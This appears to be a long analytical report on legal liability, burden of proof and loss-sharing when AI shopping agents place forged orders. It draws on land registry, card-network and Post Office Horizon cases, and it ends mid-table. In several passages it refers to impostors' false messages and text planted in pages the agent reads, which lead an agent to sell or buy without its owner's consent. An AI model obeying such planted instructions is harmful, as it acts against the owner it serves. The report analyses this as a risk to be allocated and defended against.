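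At a bank industry conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. The attorney was discussing agents that buy too much for a real owner, but the view also applies when an agent acts on a false message it should have questioned, since the software again did something its owner hadn't asked for. It applies less easily to a counterfeit agent, which does exactly what its customer, the impostor, tells it to do, because the provider's mistake in that case is enrolling the impostor.

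### Contracts that exclude liability

Providers can try to avoid this liability through their terms of service. A clause between the provider and Ana can limit what she recovers, subject to consumer law, but Ben never agreed to it. To avoid the warranty, the provider would have to tell Ben that it makes no promise about Ana's authority, which the American Restatement allows.

A notice like that would at least be honest, and Ben could respond by refusing the order, asking Ana to approve it herself, or charging more. But he may have no real choice if a few large providers bring him most of his customers and all use the same notice. A card network could solve this by making the promise a condition of registration. A legislature could solve it by refusing to enforce the notice against merchants, or by allowing only visible limits on the amount, as eIDAS does.

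Providers can also fairly object to paying when they did nothing wrong. In a 1999 Court of Appeal judgment published on BAILII, a Mr Dukes passed off one of his employees as his wife, and the employee signed a charge over property in front of a law firm's legal executive. The bank later demanded payment from the real Mrs Dukes, putting the debt at £255,121. The court held that the firm had promised the bank only to take reasonable care, and that a bank wanting an absolute guarantee should ask for one in clear terms. But the bank had hired that firm and could have negotiated its terms, whereas Ben hasn't hired Ana's provider and has only its statement that she approved the order.

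### Small and open-source providers

Strict liability could mean that only a few rich companies can afford to provide agents. The average cost is small, at 6 cents an order in the worked example, but losses are uneven. A thief who copied a provider's signing key and placed 10,000 forged orders of €100 would cause a loss of €1 million in one night, which is what 6 cents an order would raise over nearly 17 million orders. A small provider would go bankrupt, and the merchants would recover little. Solicitors are insured against such losses, but Gatehouse Chambers' *Dreamvar where do we go from here* (2018) still warned that the Dreamvar decision might prove expensive for them and their insurers.

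A visible cap on each mandate and on each day's total would make the risk easier to insure, and merchants could ask for fresh approval above the cap. Small developers could also avoid vouching for anybody by using AP2's User Credential model, in which one credential from a bank or wallet company works with many agents and merchants don't have to trust each agent's developer. The bank or wallet company vouches instead, and it has more money and has usually checked Ana's identity already. The Trusted Agent Provider model is harder on newcomers even without strict liability, since every merchant has to decide whether to trust them.

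Volunteers who publish open-source agent software tell Ben nothing about Ana, so he has no promise to enforce against them. If Ana runs the software on her own computer, no company is providing the agent. Ben can still protect himself by accepting such agents only with a credential from an issuer he trusts. If he ships €4,000 of cameras without getting that credential, he has no provider to sue, and the loss falls on him or Ana under the ordinary rules on authority.

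## The view that the loss should be shared through funds, insurance and payment networks

If nobody vouched for the agent, or the company that did has gone bankrupt, the ordinary rules leave the whole loss with Ben or Ana. On this view, a fund, an insurer or a payment network should compensate whichever of them loses, and collect the money in small amounts from everyone who trades in the same way.

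A loss of €30,000 could wipe out one person's savings, but if 100,000 people paid 30 cents each, none of them would notice. The people who pay also benefit, because they can buy from strangers in seconds without investigating them. Occasional forgeries come with that speed, and it is largely luck whether the victim is Ana or somebody else.

Compensation also makes it easier to decide who keeps the domain name in case 2. A legislature could let Ben keep it to protect reliable trade, or return it to Ana because she never agreed to sell, and whoever went without the name would receive €30,000. At the Supreme Court of New Zealand hearing in *Westpac NZ Ltd v Alan John Clark*, counsel described how this could work for land. An owner who finds a forged mortgage on her home claims compensation from the state and uses it to pay the bank, so neither loses money.

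### How an assurance fund works

Land registries run the oldest schemes of this kind. An assurance fund is a public fund that compensates people who lose land through the working of a title register. In the early Torrens systems, owners paid a small levy when their land first entered the register. In England and Wales, the state now stands behind the register, and users pay registration fees. Schedule 8 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* sets the terms:

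- **Who may claim.** Anyone who loses money because of a mistake in the register, or because somebody corrects one. An honest person whose entry was based on a forged document can claim when the registry removes it.
- **What the scheme excludes.** Claimants get nothing if their own fraud contributed to the loss or if their own carelessness was its only cause. If carelessness was part of the cause, the registry reduces the payment by a fair share.
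- **How much it pays.** The payment can't exceed the value of what the claimant lost. If the mistake stays on the register, the value is the one at the time of the mistake, so an owner whose land has since doubled in price gets half of what it would cost to replace.
- **Whether the claimant must sue first.** The schedule doesn't require it. Once the registrar has paid, the registrar can recover the money from the fraudster and take over any claims the victim had against other people.

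Many early Torrens statutes instead made the fund a last resort, so the victim first had to pursue the fraudster unless that person was dead, bankrupt or out of reach. When an impostor has disappeared, the victim may have to pay for a hopeless search before anyone considers the claim.

### The forged mortgage at French's Forest

Even with a fund, someone still has to decide whether the owner authorised the deal, as the High Court of Australia's 1990 decision in *Northside Developments v Registrar-General* shows. Northside owned land at French's Forest, near Sydney. In December 1979 one of its directors, Robert Sturgess, and his son Gerard put the company's seal on a mortgage of the land, signing as director and secretary. The mortgage secured a loan of about A$1.4 million from the finance company Barclays to other companies Robert Sturgess controlled. Northside's board had not approved the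 mortgage, and Gerard had never properly become secretary. Barclays registered the mortgage and, when the borrowers defaulted, sold the land.

Northside claimed compensation from the state. The Registrar-General replied that registration had not caused the company's loss. Under a rule of company law from the 1850s, someone who deals honestly with a company can usually assume that it followed its internal procedures. If Barclays could rely on that rule, the mortgage bound Northside, and the company would have lost its land even without registration.

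The High Court rejected the argument. Because Northside had nothing to gain from a loan to somebody else's companies, Barclays should have asked whether the board had agreed. Barclays couldn't rely on the rule, so only registration had made the mortgage effective, and Northside was entitled to compensation. Chief Justice Mason warned that if the rule were too narrow, people would have to investigate every company they dealt with, and if it were too broad, it would help fraudsters at the expense of innocent shareholders and creditors.

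A fund for AI agents would have to settle the same question first. Suppose Ana signed an open mandate to sell, and planted text made her agent sell her domain name within the mandate's limits. Agency law would probably bind her to the sale, so she would have lost the name with or without a register. A fund on the Northside model would therefore pay her nothing, even though she would be as much a victim of fraud as someone whose signature an impostor had copied.

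The decision was also generous to the lender. Northside won by showing that Barclays should have asked more questions, but Barclays kept the benefit of its mortgage and the public paid. New South Wales has since moved some of that risk to lenders by letting the registrar cancel a forged mortgage if the lender was careless.

Successful claims there have been rare. According to Mondaq, one of the few led to an award to a Mrs Van den Heuvel, after a mortgage was forged on a property she owned with her husband. The court treated her share as half because nobody had shown otherwise, and awarded her half the property's value without the mortgage. The Registrar-General sought permission to appeal in August 2010.

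### England after Swift 1st

Northside lost its land and the state compensated it. In England, an owner can often have a forged mortgage removed, and the registry then compensates the lender. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015).

In 2006 an unknown fraudster forged two mortgages on Mrs Rani's home in Ilford, east of London. The second secured a loan of £64,500 from a lender called Swift, which used £34,403 of it to pay off the first mortgage and sent the rest by cheque. Mrs Rani hadn't applied for the loan and never received the money. When nobody paid the interest, Swift tried to repossess the house. It then accepted that both mortgages were forgeries, and in 2009 the registry deleted Swift's entry.

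Swift asked the registry for compensation, but the registrar refused, saying that Swift had lost nothing. Mrs Rani lived in the house, and the rights of someone living in a property can bind a lender even if they don't appear on the register. The registrar therefore argued that her right to have the forged mortgage removed had bound Swift from the start, so the mortgage's entry on the register had never been worth anything.

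The Court of Appeal had accepted a similar argument in 1906, when it held that a Mr Odell, who had paid for a mortgage transferred to him by a forged document, lost nothing by the correction because the forgery had given him nothing. Parliament reversed that result in 1925 by deeming honest people in his position to have suffered a loss. In *Swift*, Lord Justice Patten held that the registrar's argument would contradict this rule. Mrs Rani had a right to remove the mortgage only because somebody had forged it, and the rule was meant for forgeries. The court upheld an award of £90,658.99.

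The court also declined to follow its own 2002 decision in *Malory*, which said that an innocent buyer under a forged transfer got only bare legal title while the real owner kept the true ownership. Under *Malory*, hardly anyone registered under a forgery could have shown a loss. The law firm Walker Morris wrote that payments had been so hard to obtain before *Swift* that the state guarantee was "a somewhat empty promise".

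The owner doesn't always get the land back. If a buyer under a forged transfer has moved in, a court normally can't correct the register without that buyer's consent unless the buyer's fraud or carelessness helped cause the mistake, or it would be unjust to leave the entry alone. Possession therefore often decides who keeps the property, and the other party gets compensation. Domain names have no equally clear equivalent of possession, though a court might ask who had been running a website on the name.

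### What the English guarantee costs

HM Land Registry paid £779,088 for losses and £153,798 for costs on five fraud and forgery claims in the year to March 2026 (HM Land Registry, 2026). The five claims were fewer than 1% of the 775 it paid that year but made up 38% of the money. The largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer.

The registry received about 4.6 million applications to create or change entries that year, so the fraud payments cost about 20 pence per application. The payments were less than 0.2% of the registry's £496.8 million fee income.

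The year before, HM Land Registry made four fraud payments totalling £398,964, according to its report *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025). It identified 86 of about 4.4 million applications as fraudulent, or roughly one in 51,500. That count includes only the frauds it found, and some take years to come to light.

These figures show that a guarantee can be very cheap, but land is an unusually favourable case. A land sale takes weeks and usually involves lawyers on both sides, while an AI agent can place an order in seconds. The worked example on carelessness assumed one forged order in 500, about a hundred times the rate the registry found.

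### Card networks and the merchant's share

Card networks run a much larger private scheme, under which cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the networks do this voluntarily and charge merchants interchange fees, a small part of each sale, to cover the expense.

If Ben loses a chargeback dispute over cameras bought with Ana's card, he loses both the cameras and the €4,000, although he paid interchange fees on every sale. The promise protects Ana by moving the loss to him. A large retailer can spread it over millions of sales by raising prices slightly, but a €4,000 chargeback may wipe out a small shop's profit for the month.

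Payment networks can share fraud losses more widely. When a customer passes their bank's security check during an online payment, network rules generally move the fraud loss from the merchant to that bank, which can spread it over all its cardholders. Merchants do not yet have comparable assurance for orders that an AI agent places while its owner is absent.

Disputes over agents' orders may also be harder to decide. According to Chargebacks911, which handles disputes for merchants, fraud systems look for signs of human behaviour, such as shopping habits and the customer's device. The company warns that software behaves so methodically that an honest order may look suspicious and a fraudulent one may be hard to pick out (The Paypers, 2026, a payments trade publication). Chargebacks911 sells a product for this problem, but the point is plausible.

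The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose cheaper payment systems that lack the card networks' refunds. It suggests private rules that would apply to developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Such rules could require every participant to pay into a common fund, much as UK banks must now share the cost of refunding many payment scams.

### American Express and its cover for registered agents

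According to The Paypers, American Express's commitment covers erroneous purchases by registered agents. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks otherwise hold customers responsible for purchases by agents those customers authorised.

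The promise concerns mistakes by agents, so how far it covers impostors depends on the fraud:

- If an impostor sends Ana's registered agent a false message, the agent has made a mistake by obeying the wrong person. This is the best argument for cover, and it is also where Ana most needs it, because an ordinary bank could say that she gave the agent access to her card.
- If an impostor enrols a counterfeit agent in Ana's name, the agent does exactly what its customer wants, which is hard to call an error. But Ana never authorised that agent, so the usual promise on unauthorised payments should protect her.
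- If a thief uses her card details through unregistered software, the new cover doesn't apply, and she again relies on the usual promise.

This leaves open whether American Express or Ben bears the loss. American Express runs its network and issues many of its own cards, so it could absorb the cost itself. Visa and Mastercard don't issue cards, so they would have to agree on similar cover with the banks that do.

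### Title insurance and insurance for AI

Title insurance is the main private alternative to an assurance fund for land. A buyer or lender pays a single premium, and the insurer compensates them if somebody else has a better claim. The lender in the Van den Heuvel case had such a policy. Unlike a public fund, an insurer can examine a deal first and refuse to cover it. In case 2, a domain marketplace could offer Ben a policy for his €30,000 purchase, and the insurer would have good reason to contact Ana before issuing it.

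Insurance for AI failures mostly covers poor performance rather than impersonation. The German reinsurer Munich Re has for several years sold cover to companies whose AI models perform worse than promised. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims caused by AI that underperforms. An agent fooled by a good forgery may be performing as well as it ever did, so such a policy might pay nothing. Some business crime policies do cover losses from impersonation, usually up to a lower limit than for other crimes. Ben would have to check whether his covers goods he shipped as well as money he sent.

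### Careless lenders and careful customers

One objection is that people take less care when somebody else pays. In *Swift*, the lender recovered in full, even though nobody suggested that it had asked Mrs Rani about her rights and got no answer, or that it didn't know she lived in the house. If a fund paid Ben every time, he would have little reason to question an order for €4,000 of cameras going to a new address.

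English law partly meets this objection by reducing payments to careless claimants. The body that pays also has a reason to prevent fraud. HM Land Registry says that it stopped fraudulent applications against property worth more than £63 million in 2025–26, and that its free Property Alert service has more than 900,000 accounts. In one case, the owners of a £360,000 bungalow received an alert about a transfer, visited the property, and found changed locks and a For Sale sign. The registry cancelled the application. A fund for AI agents could likewise notify people whenever somebody enrolled an agent in their name.

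Sharing the loss also makes careful people pay for careless ones. Merchants build interchange fees into their prices, so customers who pay cash help fund refunds for people who use cards. A flat levy on AI agents' orders would be fairer, since people who shop in person wouldn't contribute, but it would still charge a provider that checks identities thoroughly as much as one that doesn't. A fund could vary the levy with each provider's fraud record, as car insurers do with drivers. New providers would have no record, and a high starting rate would make it harder for them to compete.

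### A fund that one attack could empty

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. If one house burns down, the houses in other towns are no more likely to burn. But a stolen provider key could produce thousands of forged orders at once, and a flaw in a popular model could expose every agent that uses it.

Even under the English scheme, fraud claims vary from year to year. HM Land Registry received nine new fraud claims in 2025–26, valued at about £6 million, more than six times what it paid for fraud that year. Claims often settle for much less, and the Treasury funds the registry's provision for them. A private fund with no government behind it would need large reserves or another insurer, and its members would pay for either.

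A fund can limit its payments with a cap, which sets the most it will pay, or an excess, which is the first part of a loss that the victim bears. The two have very different effects. In an invented example, a fund faces claims for 600 forged orders of €100, ten of €4,000 and two domain names worth €30,000 each, all from different victims.

| Rule | Claims paid | Total paid | Largest loss left with one victim |
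| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 612 | €160,000 | €0 |
| Excess of €200 per claim | 12 | €97,600 | €200 |
| Cap of €5,000 per claim | 612 | €110,000 | €25,000 |

The excess saves more money than the cap and avoids 600 small disputes. The cap leaves the two worst-hit victims with most of their losses, which defeats the purpose of the fund. However, if the excess applied to each order, a single shop that received all 600 small orders would lose €60,000, so it should apply to each victim's total losses over a year.

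A daily cap on each agent or signing key makes more sense, but merchants would have to know whether the day's cover had run out. Ben's software could check this before an order ships, much as a card terminal checks whether a payment is within the customer's limit. Owners can also set a cap themselves. Painter recommends giving an agent access only to a separate bank account with a limited balance.

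The fund can also recover money from whoever was at fault. HM Land Registry recovered about 25% of what it paid out in 2024–25 (£399,185) and about 5% in 2025–26 (£112,192). Recoveries from agent providers could be higher, because a provider that enrolled an impostor without checking is easier to find than the impostor. The fund could pay Ben within days, then take over his claim for breach of the provider's promise of authority and pursue it with lawyers he couldn't afford.

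Finally, the fund could refuse to cover orders from unregistered agents, as American Express does. Registration would let the fund set a levy, apply daily limits and know whom to pursue. This exclusion should apply only to people who, like Ben, chose to deal with the agent. If an impostor uses an unregistered agent to sell Ana's domain name, and the register's rules let Ben keep it, the fund should still pay her.

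## Who must prove that the instruction was forged

Before a fund compensates Ana for a forged sale, somebody has to decide whether the sale was forged. In a dispute, Ana denies giving the instruction, Ben points to his records, and the impostor isn't available to question. If the evidence doesn't settle it, a court finds against whoever has the burden of proof. A rule that never binds an impersonated owner does little for Ana if she has to prove the impersonation and can't.

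The six answers first differ on who must prove what. If Ana is bound only by her consent, Ben has to prove that she consented. If a deal that passed the checks is binding, he only has to prove that it passed. If he sues the agent provider for a false promise of authority, he has to prove that Ana did not consent. Under the consent rule, Ben can therefore lose both his claim against Ana and his claim against the provider if the evidence is evenly balanced.

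### Why a denial is hard to prove and hard to refute

Ana has to show that she didn't give the instruction. People accused of signing a document can sometimes show that they were elsewhere, but an AI agent can shop while its owner is asleep or at work, so an alibi proves almost nothing. If malware copied her signing key, it may have left no trace on her phone.

Ben can't easily show that Ana is lying either. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. Ana could order the cameras herself, have them sent to a parcel locker, collect them, and tell her bank that she had never heard of Ben's shop. Merchants call this friendly fraud. It would leave Ben with the same signed mandate, order and delivery record as a real impersonation.

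Some false denials are sincere. Ana may have told her agent in October to buy a camera if the price fell, and forgotten by December. Or her son may have asked the agent for one on the family tablet. FBT Gibbons points out that if the system can't reproduce the original instruction, the owner's account of what they meant is hard to contest or confirm.

Estimates of how many denials are false have the same weakness, because they require separating true denials from false ones, often using the records that failed to settle the disputes.

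### How much a passed check proves

Under section 9 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an order that passes a security procedure is only evidence that the order was Ana's act. The section creates no presumption in Ben's favor, so he has to prove that the order was her act.

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank that wants a consumer to bear the loss from a disputed transfer must prove that the consumer authorised it, or that the conditions for the consumer's limited liability are met. The Truth in Lending Act has a similar rule for credit cards.

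When a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the payment firm to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical fault. Even then, the firm's record that someone used the card or app is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, was grossly negligent or committed fraud. Regulation 75 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 sets the same rules.

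If the bank refunds Ana and starts a chargeback, Ben has to produce the evidence. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the evidence Visa accepts from a merchant includes proof of delivery to a verified address, or proof that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase. Such evidence works fairly well against friendly fraud by regular customers. It works badly when an impostor sends a false message to Ana's own agent, because the device and card will match and Ana will appear to be lying.

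German courts have worked out the most useful test for how far a bank may rely on its own security. In 2016 the Bundesgerichtshof considered a transfer of €235,000 that left a company's account overdrawn. Somebody had entered the correct PIN and a one-time code sent by text message, and the company denied authorising the transfer. The lower courts found for the bank, but the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back. It held that a court may infer authorisation from a passed check, a form of reasoning called prima facie evidence, only under two conditions:

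- The procedure was, in general, practically impossible to defeat at the time of the payment.
- The bank applied it properly, and it worked without error on that occasion.

The customer can then defeat the inference by proving facts that point to an unauthorised payment, and need not show how an attacker succeeded. The court also refused to infer from a passed check that the customer was grossly negligent.

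AP2 would have difficulty meeting the first condition today, given the attacks that Aviv and colleagues catalogued. A mandate that Ana signs on a well-protected phone after a fingerprint check comes closer to meeting it than one her agent signs for her.

Article 25 of the EU's eIDAS regulation gives a qualified electronic signature, which is backed by a supervised certifier, the same legal effect as a handwritten one. This leaves much to national law. In Germany, someone who relies on a private paper document normally has to prove that a disputed signature is genuine. For a qualified electronic signature, however, courts presume under section 371a of the Code of Civil Procedure that it is genuine, unless facts raise serious doubts that the key's owner made the statement.

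Companies use electronic seals instead of signatures. Under Article 35, a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data came from the company and has not been altered. If Ana's agent provider seals a mandate saying that she approved the order, the presumption covers the origin and integrity of that statement, but not its truth. An ordinary mandate is neither a qualified signature nor a qualified seal unless a qualified certifier backs the key. UNCITRAL's Article 13 goes further than these rules, because Ana would be bound by an order that passed a check she had agreed to, even if she proved it was forged.

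### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office installed the Horizon accounting system in its branches in the late 1990s. The subpostmasters who ran many of these branches had to make good any shortfall it showed.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer evidence from criminal trials in England and Wales unless the prosecution showed that the computer was working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission recommended repealing it in 1997, partly because prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can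 show otherwise.

More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown (2025), compared with about 90 in the previous eleven years. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that engineers at Fujitsu, the supplier, could alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

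The presumption was not the only cause, since the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. But the presumption made that failure decisive because, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut it.

Civil defendants had the same difficulty. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, for about £25,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He had no lawyer, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Ana would be in much the same position if an agent provider's log showed her approval and she had to prove that the log was misleading.

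Reform has been slow. In the 2026 debates on the Victims and Courts Bill, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through an amendment printed in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* papers. On 10 March, Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026) records that he also cited a letter from the minister comparing other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process. He said that none of their criminal courts had ground to a halt.

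The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show why officials hesitate. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. They approved a draft rule for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the rule concerned hearsay, and the *1 May 2026 agenda* described its aim as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, do not change the hearsay part, so the presumption remains.

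Probable Futures, an academic group that answered the ministry's call for evidence, proposes a middle course. It would apply more scrutiny to complex probabilistic systems than to regulated, rule-based devices such as breath testers, and would put the burden on the prosecution and its experts. A language model that decides whose messages to obey belongs in the first group, while the code that verifies a signature is closer to the second.

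None of this settles what happens in civil courts, where Ben would sue Ana. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot asking for changes to the civil rules too. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a record without proper access to the system that produced it.

Horizon's records were wrong because the software was faulty, but a mandate can also mislead when the software works perfectly, as when a thief uses Ana's copied key. A court could correctly presume that every computer involved was working, but that would not help it decide whether Ana gave the order.

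### What an agent deal leaves behind

When an AI agent places an order, several companies keep records of it. The table shows what each record could reveal about the four kinds of forgery.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandates and signed cart | Ben, the payment companies, the agent provider | A reused mandate or an order outside Ana's limits, but otherwise none of the four |
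| Receipts and delivery record | Ben, his payment processor, the courier | Where the goods went, which may point to an impostor but rarely shows the method |
| Login, device and approval records | The agent provider or wallet company | A stolen account, through a new device; a copied key, if no session matches the signature |
| Enrolment file | The agent provider or credential issuer | A counterfeit agent, through false documents or a phone number that isn't Ana's |
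| Messages sent to the agent | The agent provider, or Ana if she runs the software | A false message, through the sender's permanent ID |
| Pages, emails and files the agent read | The agent provider, or Ana if she runs the software | Planted text |

Ben has records of the order, but the provider holds most of the records that show who placed it. The provider may also be liable if the instruction was forged, so it has a reason to withhold those records. FBT Gibbons argues that a platform that doesn't keep intelligible records is in effect deciding who will lose a later dispute. The firm also stresses that the settings in force when the agent acted matter more than those Ana chose weeks earlier.

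Getting the records may cost more than the claim is worth. In England, a €4,000 claim would normally go to the small claims track, where the ordinary rules on disclosing documents don't apply. Requiring providers to hand over the records whenever an owner denies authorising an order would help Ana more than most changes to the burden of proof. A court could enforce this requirement by assuming that any missing records would have helped her.

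According to TinyFish, Visa's April 2026 rules already require agent platforms to keep the customer's consent agreement for as long as the relationship lasts and order confirmations for at least 120 days. Visa still has no separate dispute category for agent transactions, so Ana would dispute the charge under the same category as any other online card fraud.

### Disputes between agents and checks on current authority

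Some developers want to build dispute procedures into the transaction itself. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, drafts a protocol in which software decides disputes that can be settled from the signed records, such as whether the agent exceeded its mandate or used an expired credential. Arbitrators decide whether the goods or services were what the buyer asked for. An agent may report a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute.

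Under the draft's standard terms, a dispute over Ben's €4,000 order would go to a panel of human arbitrators. Ana would have fourteen days to file and would pay a fee of 10% of the order's value, refundable if she won. A third party would hold the payment in escrow until the dispute ended.

Escrow would help both sides, because nobody would have to recover money that had already been paid out. The rest of the procedure handles forgery badly. Silence counts as approval, and Ana may be silent because she doesn't know the order exists. An impostor who enrolled as Ana would also have signed the arbitration agreement. Stone accepts part of this. The draft covers only business deals within the United States, and if somebody contests the validity of the mandate, as Ana does, the procedure stops and waits for an outside legal forum.

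In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, designed by their company, ChainIT, which checks authority again just before the money moves. A valid signature can outlast the permission behind it, as when a company withdraws an employee's power to buy but the employee's agent keeps its key. The system therefore looks up the current permission for each transaction and issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. A new payee, a changed destination or a value above the agent's limits requires fresh biometric approval from an authorised person.

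This check would stop an impostor who used an old mandate or a key that Ana had already cancelled. It would also produce a much better record, because each approval would relate to one exact payment. But it compares the order only with the permission the system has on file. If an impostor enrolled as Ana, that permission is the impostor's. If a false message makes her real agent buy within its limits, the order passes the check.

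### What would show how far a mandate should bind

A legislature could make a signed mandate conclusive proof that Ana gave the instruction, treat it as proof until she shows otherwise, or give it no special force. Genuine orders rarely reach a court, so supporters of conclusive mandates would be using the wrong figure if they argued that nearly all signed orders are genuine.

In an invented example, agents place a million orders, of which impostors forge 1,000. The owners deny all 1,000 forged orders, and another 500 owners deny orders they did authorize. The signature correctly shows who gave the instruction for 999 of every 1,000 orders, but it is misleading in two-thirds of the disputes.

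The next table compares the rules for these 1,500 disputes, assuming that the available records may be inconclusive but are never misleading.

| Rule | Assumption | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mandate is conclusive | None | 1,000 owners pay for forged orders |
| The owner must disprove it and can get the provider's records | 90% of impersonated owners succeed | 100 owners pay for forged orders |
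| The owner must disprove it without those records | 20% of impersonated owners succeed | 800 owners pay for forged orders |
| The merchant must prove that the owner gave the instruction | Merchants disprove 70% of false denials | 150 merchants lose payment for genuine orders |

On these figures, a presumption is the best rule if Ana can see the provider's records, but nearly as bad as a conclusive mandate if she can't. A presumption would also work better if there were fewer forgeries. With 50 forged orders instead of 1,000, it would start out correct in ten of eleven disputes, but conclusive mandates would still make 50 innocent people pay. A fund could compensate them cheaply, but it would first have to distinguish them from the 500 people whose denials were false.

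The missing evidence is therefore how many disowned orders turn out to be forged, and how often the surviving records show it. Providers and card networks hold much of the data for the first figure, and an experiment could supply the second. Researchers would forge orders by each of the four methods, mix them with genuine orders whose buyers had agreed to deny them, and give adjudicators only the records that each party would have in a real dispute. If adjudicators could rarely tell the two apart, a presumption against the owner would be almost conclusive in practice. If they nearly always could when they had the provider's file, the law could reasonably presume that a mandate was genuine, as long as the presumption lapsed whenever the provider refused to disclose that file.

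## Whether bearing losses makes people prevent them

Rules about who must prove a forgery also affect how hard people try to prevent one. A merchant or agent provider has much more reason to stop forged orders if it usually loses these disputes than if it usually wins them. Most of the six answers rely on some version of the claim that people take more care when they bear the loss. Those who want the merchant, the careless party or the provider to pay expect the payer to become more careful. Critics of a compensation fund expect people who no longer pay to become less careful. Finality is also easier to defend if Ana will guard her signing key better once a thief can bind her with it. Only the view that she is never bound doesn't need the claim, because it depends on her lack of consent.

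Payment fraud offers three large tests. In the first, two countries made different parties bear the same kind of loss. In the other two, a new rule changed who bore the loss, starting on a known date.

### Disputed cash withdrawals in the United States and Britain

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how the United States and Britain handled disputed cash withdrawals in the 1980s and early 1990s. In these disputes, a customer denied making a withdrawal, but the bank's computer showed that somebody had used her card and PIN. In the United States, a court believed a customer over bank experts who said she must have made the withdrawal. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers that they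 were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

Anderson thought the rule that banks must prove who took the money had encouraged them to adopt encryption and video cameras. Camera footage can serve as that proof. False claims cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year.

In Britain, the banks' denials made fraud harder to see. Thefts by bank staff tended to happen at machines near the victim's home, and the banks took this as a sign that customers had been careless with their cards. They kept no central record of complaints, which might have corrected this mistake. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals each day. During a lawsuit against the banks, the admitted rate rose in stages to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000, or 300 a day.

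Anderson did not measure whether fraud was lower in the United States. The evidence came from interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements, published work, and the plaintiffs' side of the lawsuit, for which Anderson was the expert witness. Anderson (2015) recalls in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* that 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million.

One of Anderson's figures complicates the comparison. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of them had bought the secure hardware that Visa and Mastercard expected them to use. The hardware was meant to stop programmers at one bank from learning the PINs of another bank's customers, so a bank that paid only for its own customers' losses had a weak reason to buy it.

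### Chip cards in American shops

Wagman, writing about ChatGPT Wallet, offers the US card industry's move to chips as a model for AI agents. Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. According to a Kansas City Fed briefing by the economist Fumiko Hayashi, the card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that some losses would move from banks to merchants on 1 October 2015. A merchant would pay for fraud in its shop if the customer's bank had issued a chip card but the merchant had no terminal to read it. If both or neither had adopted chips, the bank would still pay. Fuel stations had until October 2020.

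Merchants bought chip terminals, and the share of in-person credit and debit card payments authenticated by chip rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, though prepaid cards lagged.

It is harder to say whether fraud fell. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) surveyed the card networks for the Federal Reserve in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. From 2015 to 2016, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud hardly changed as a share of spending, at about 13.5 cents per $100.

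Criminals moving online can explain at most $770 million of the $1.17 billion rise in remote fraud in the first year, because in-person fraud fell by only that much. The other $400 million or so needs another explanation. Online fraud was also rising before the shift. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2025) reports that the online fraud rate for debit cards on the large networks (Visa, Mastercard and Discover) rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. Many other countries saw online fraud surge after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that US criminals had less reason to move because in-person fraud was still easy, and that US firms already had better defences against online fraud. The amount that moved online in the first year is therefore somewhere between nothing and $770 million, and the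 published figures can't narrow it much.

The longer record of counterfeit debit card fraud in shops is mixed:

| Cents lost to counterfeits per $100 spent in shops | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
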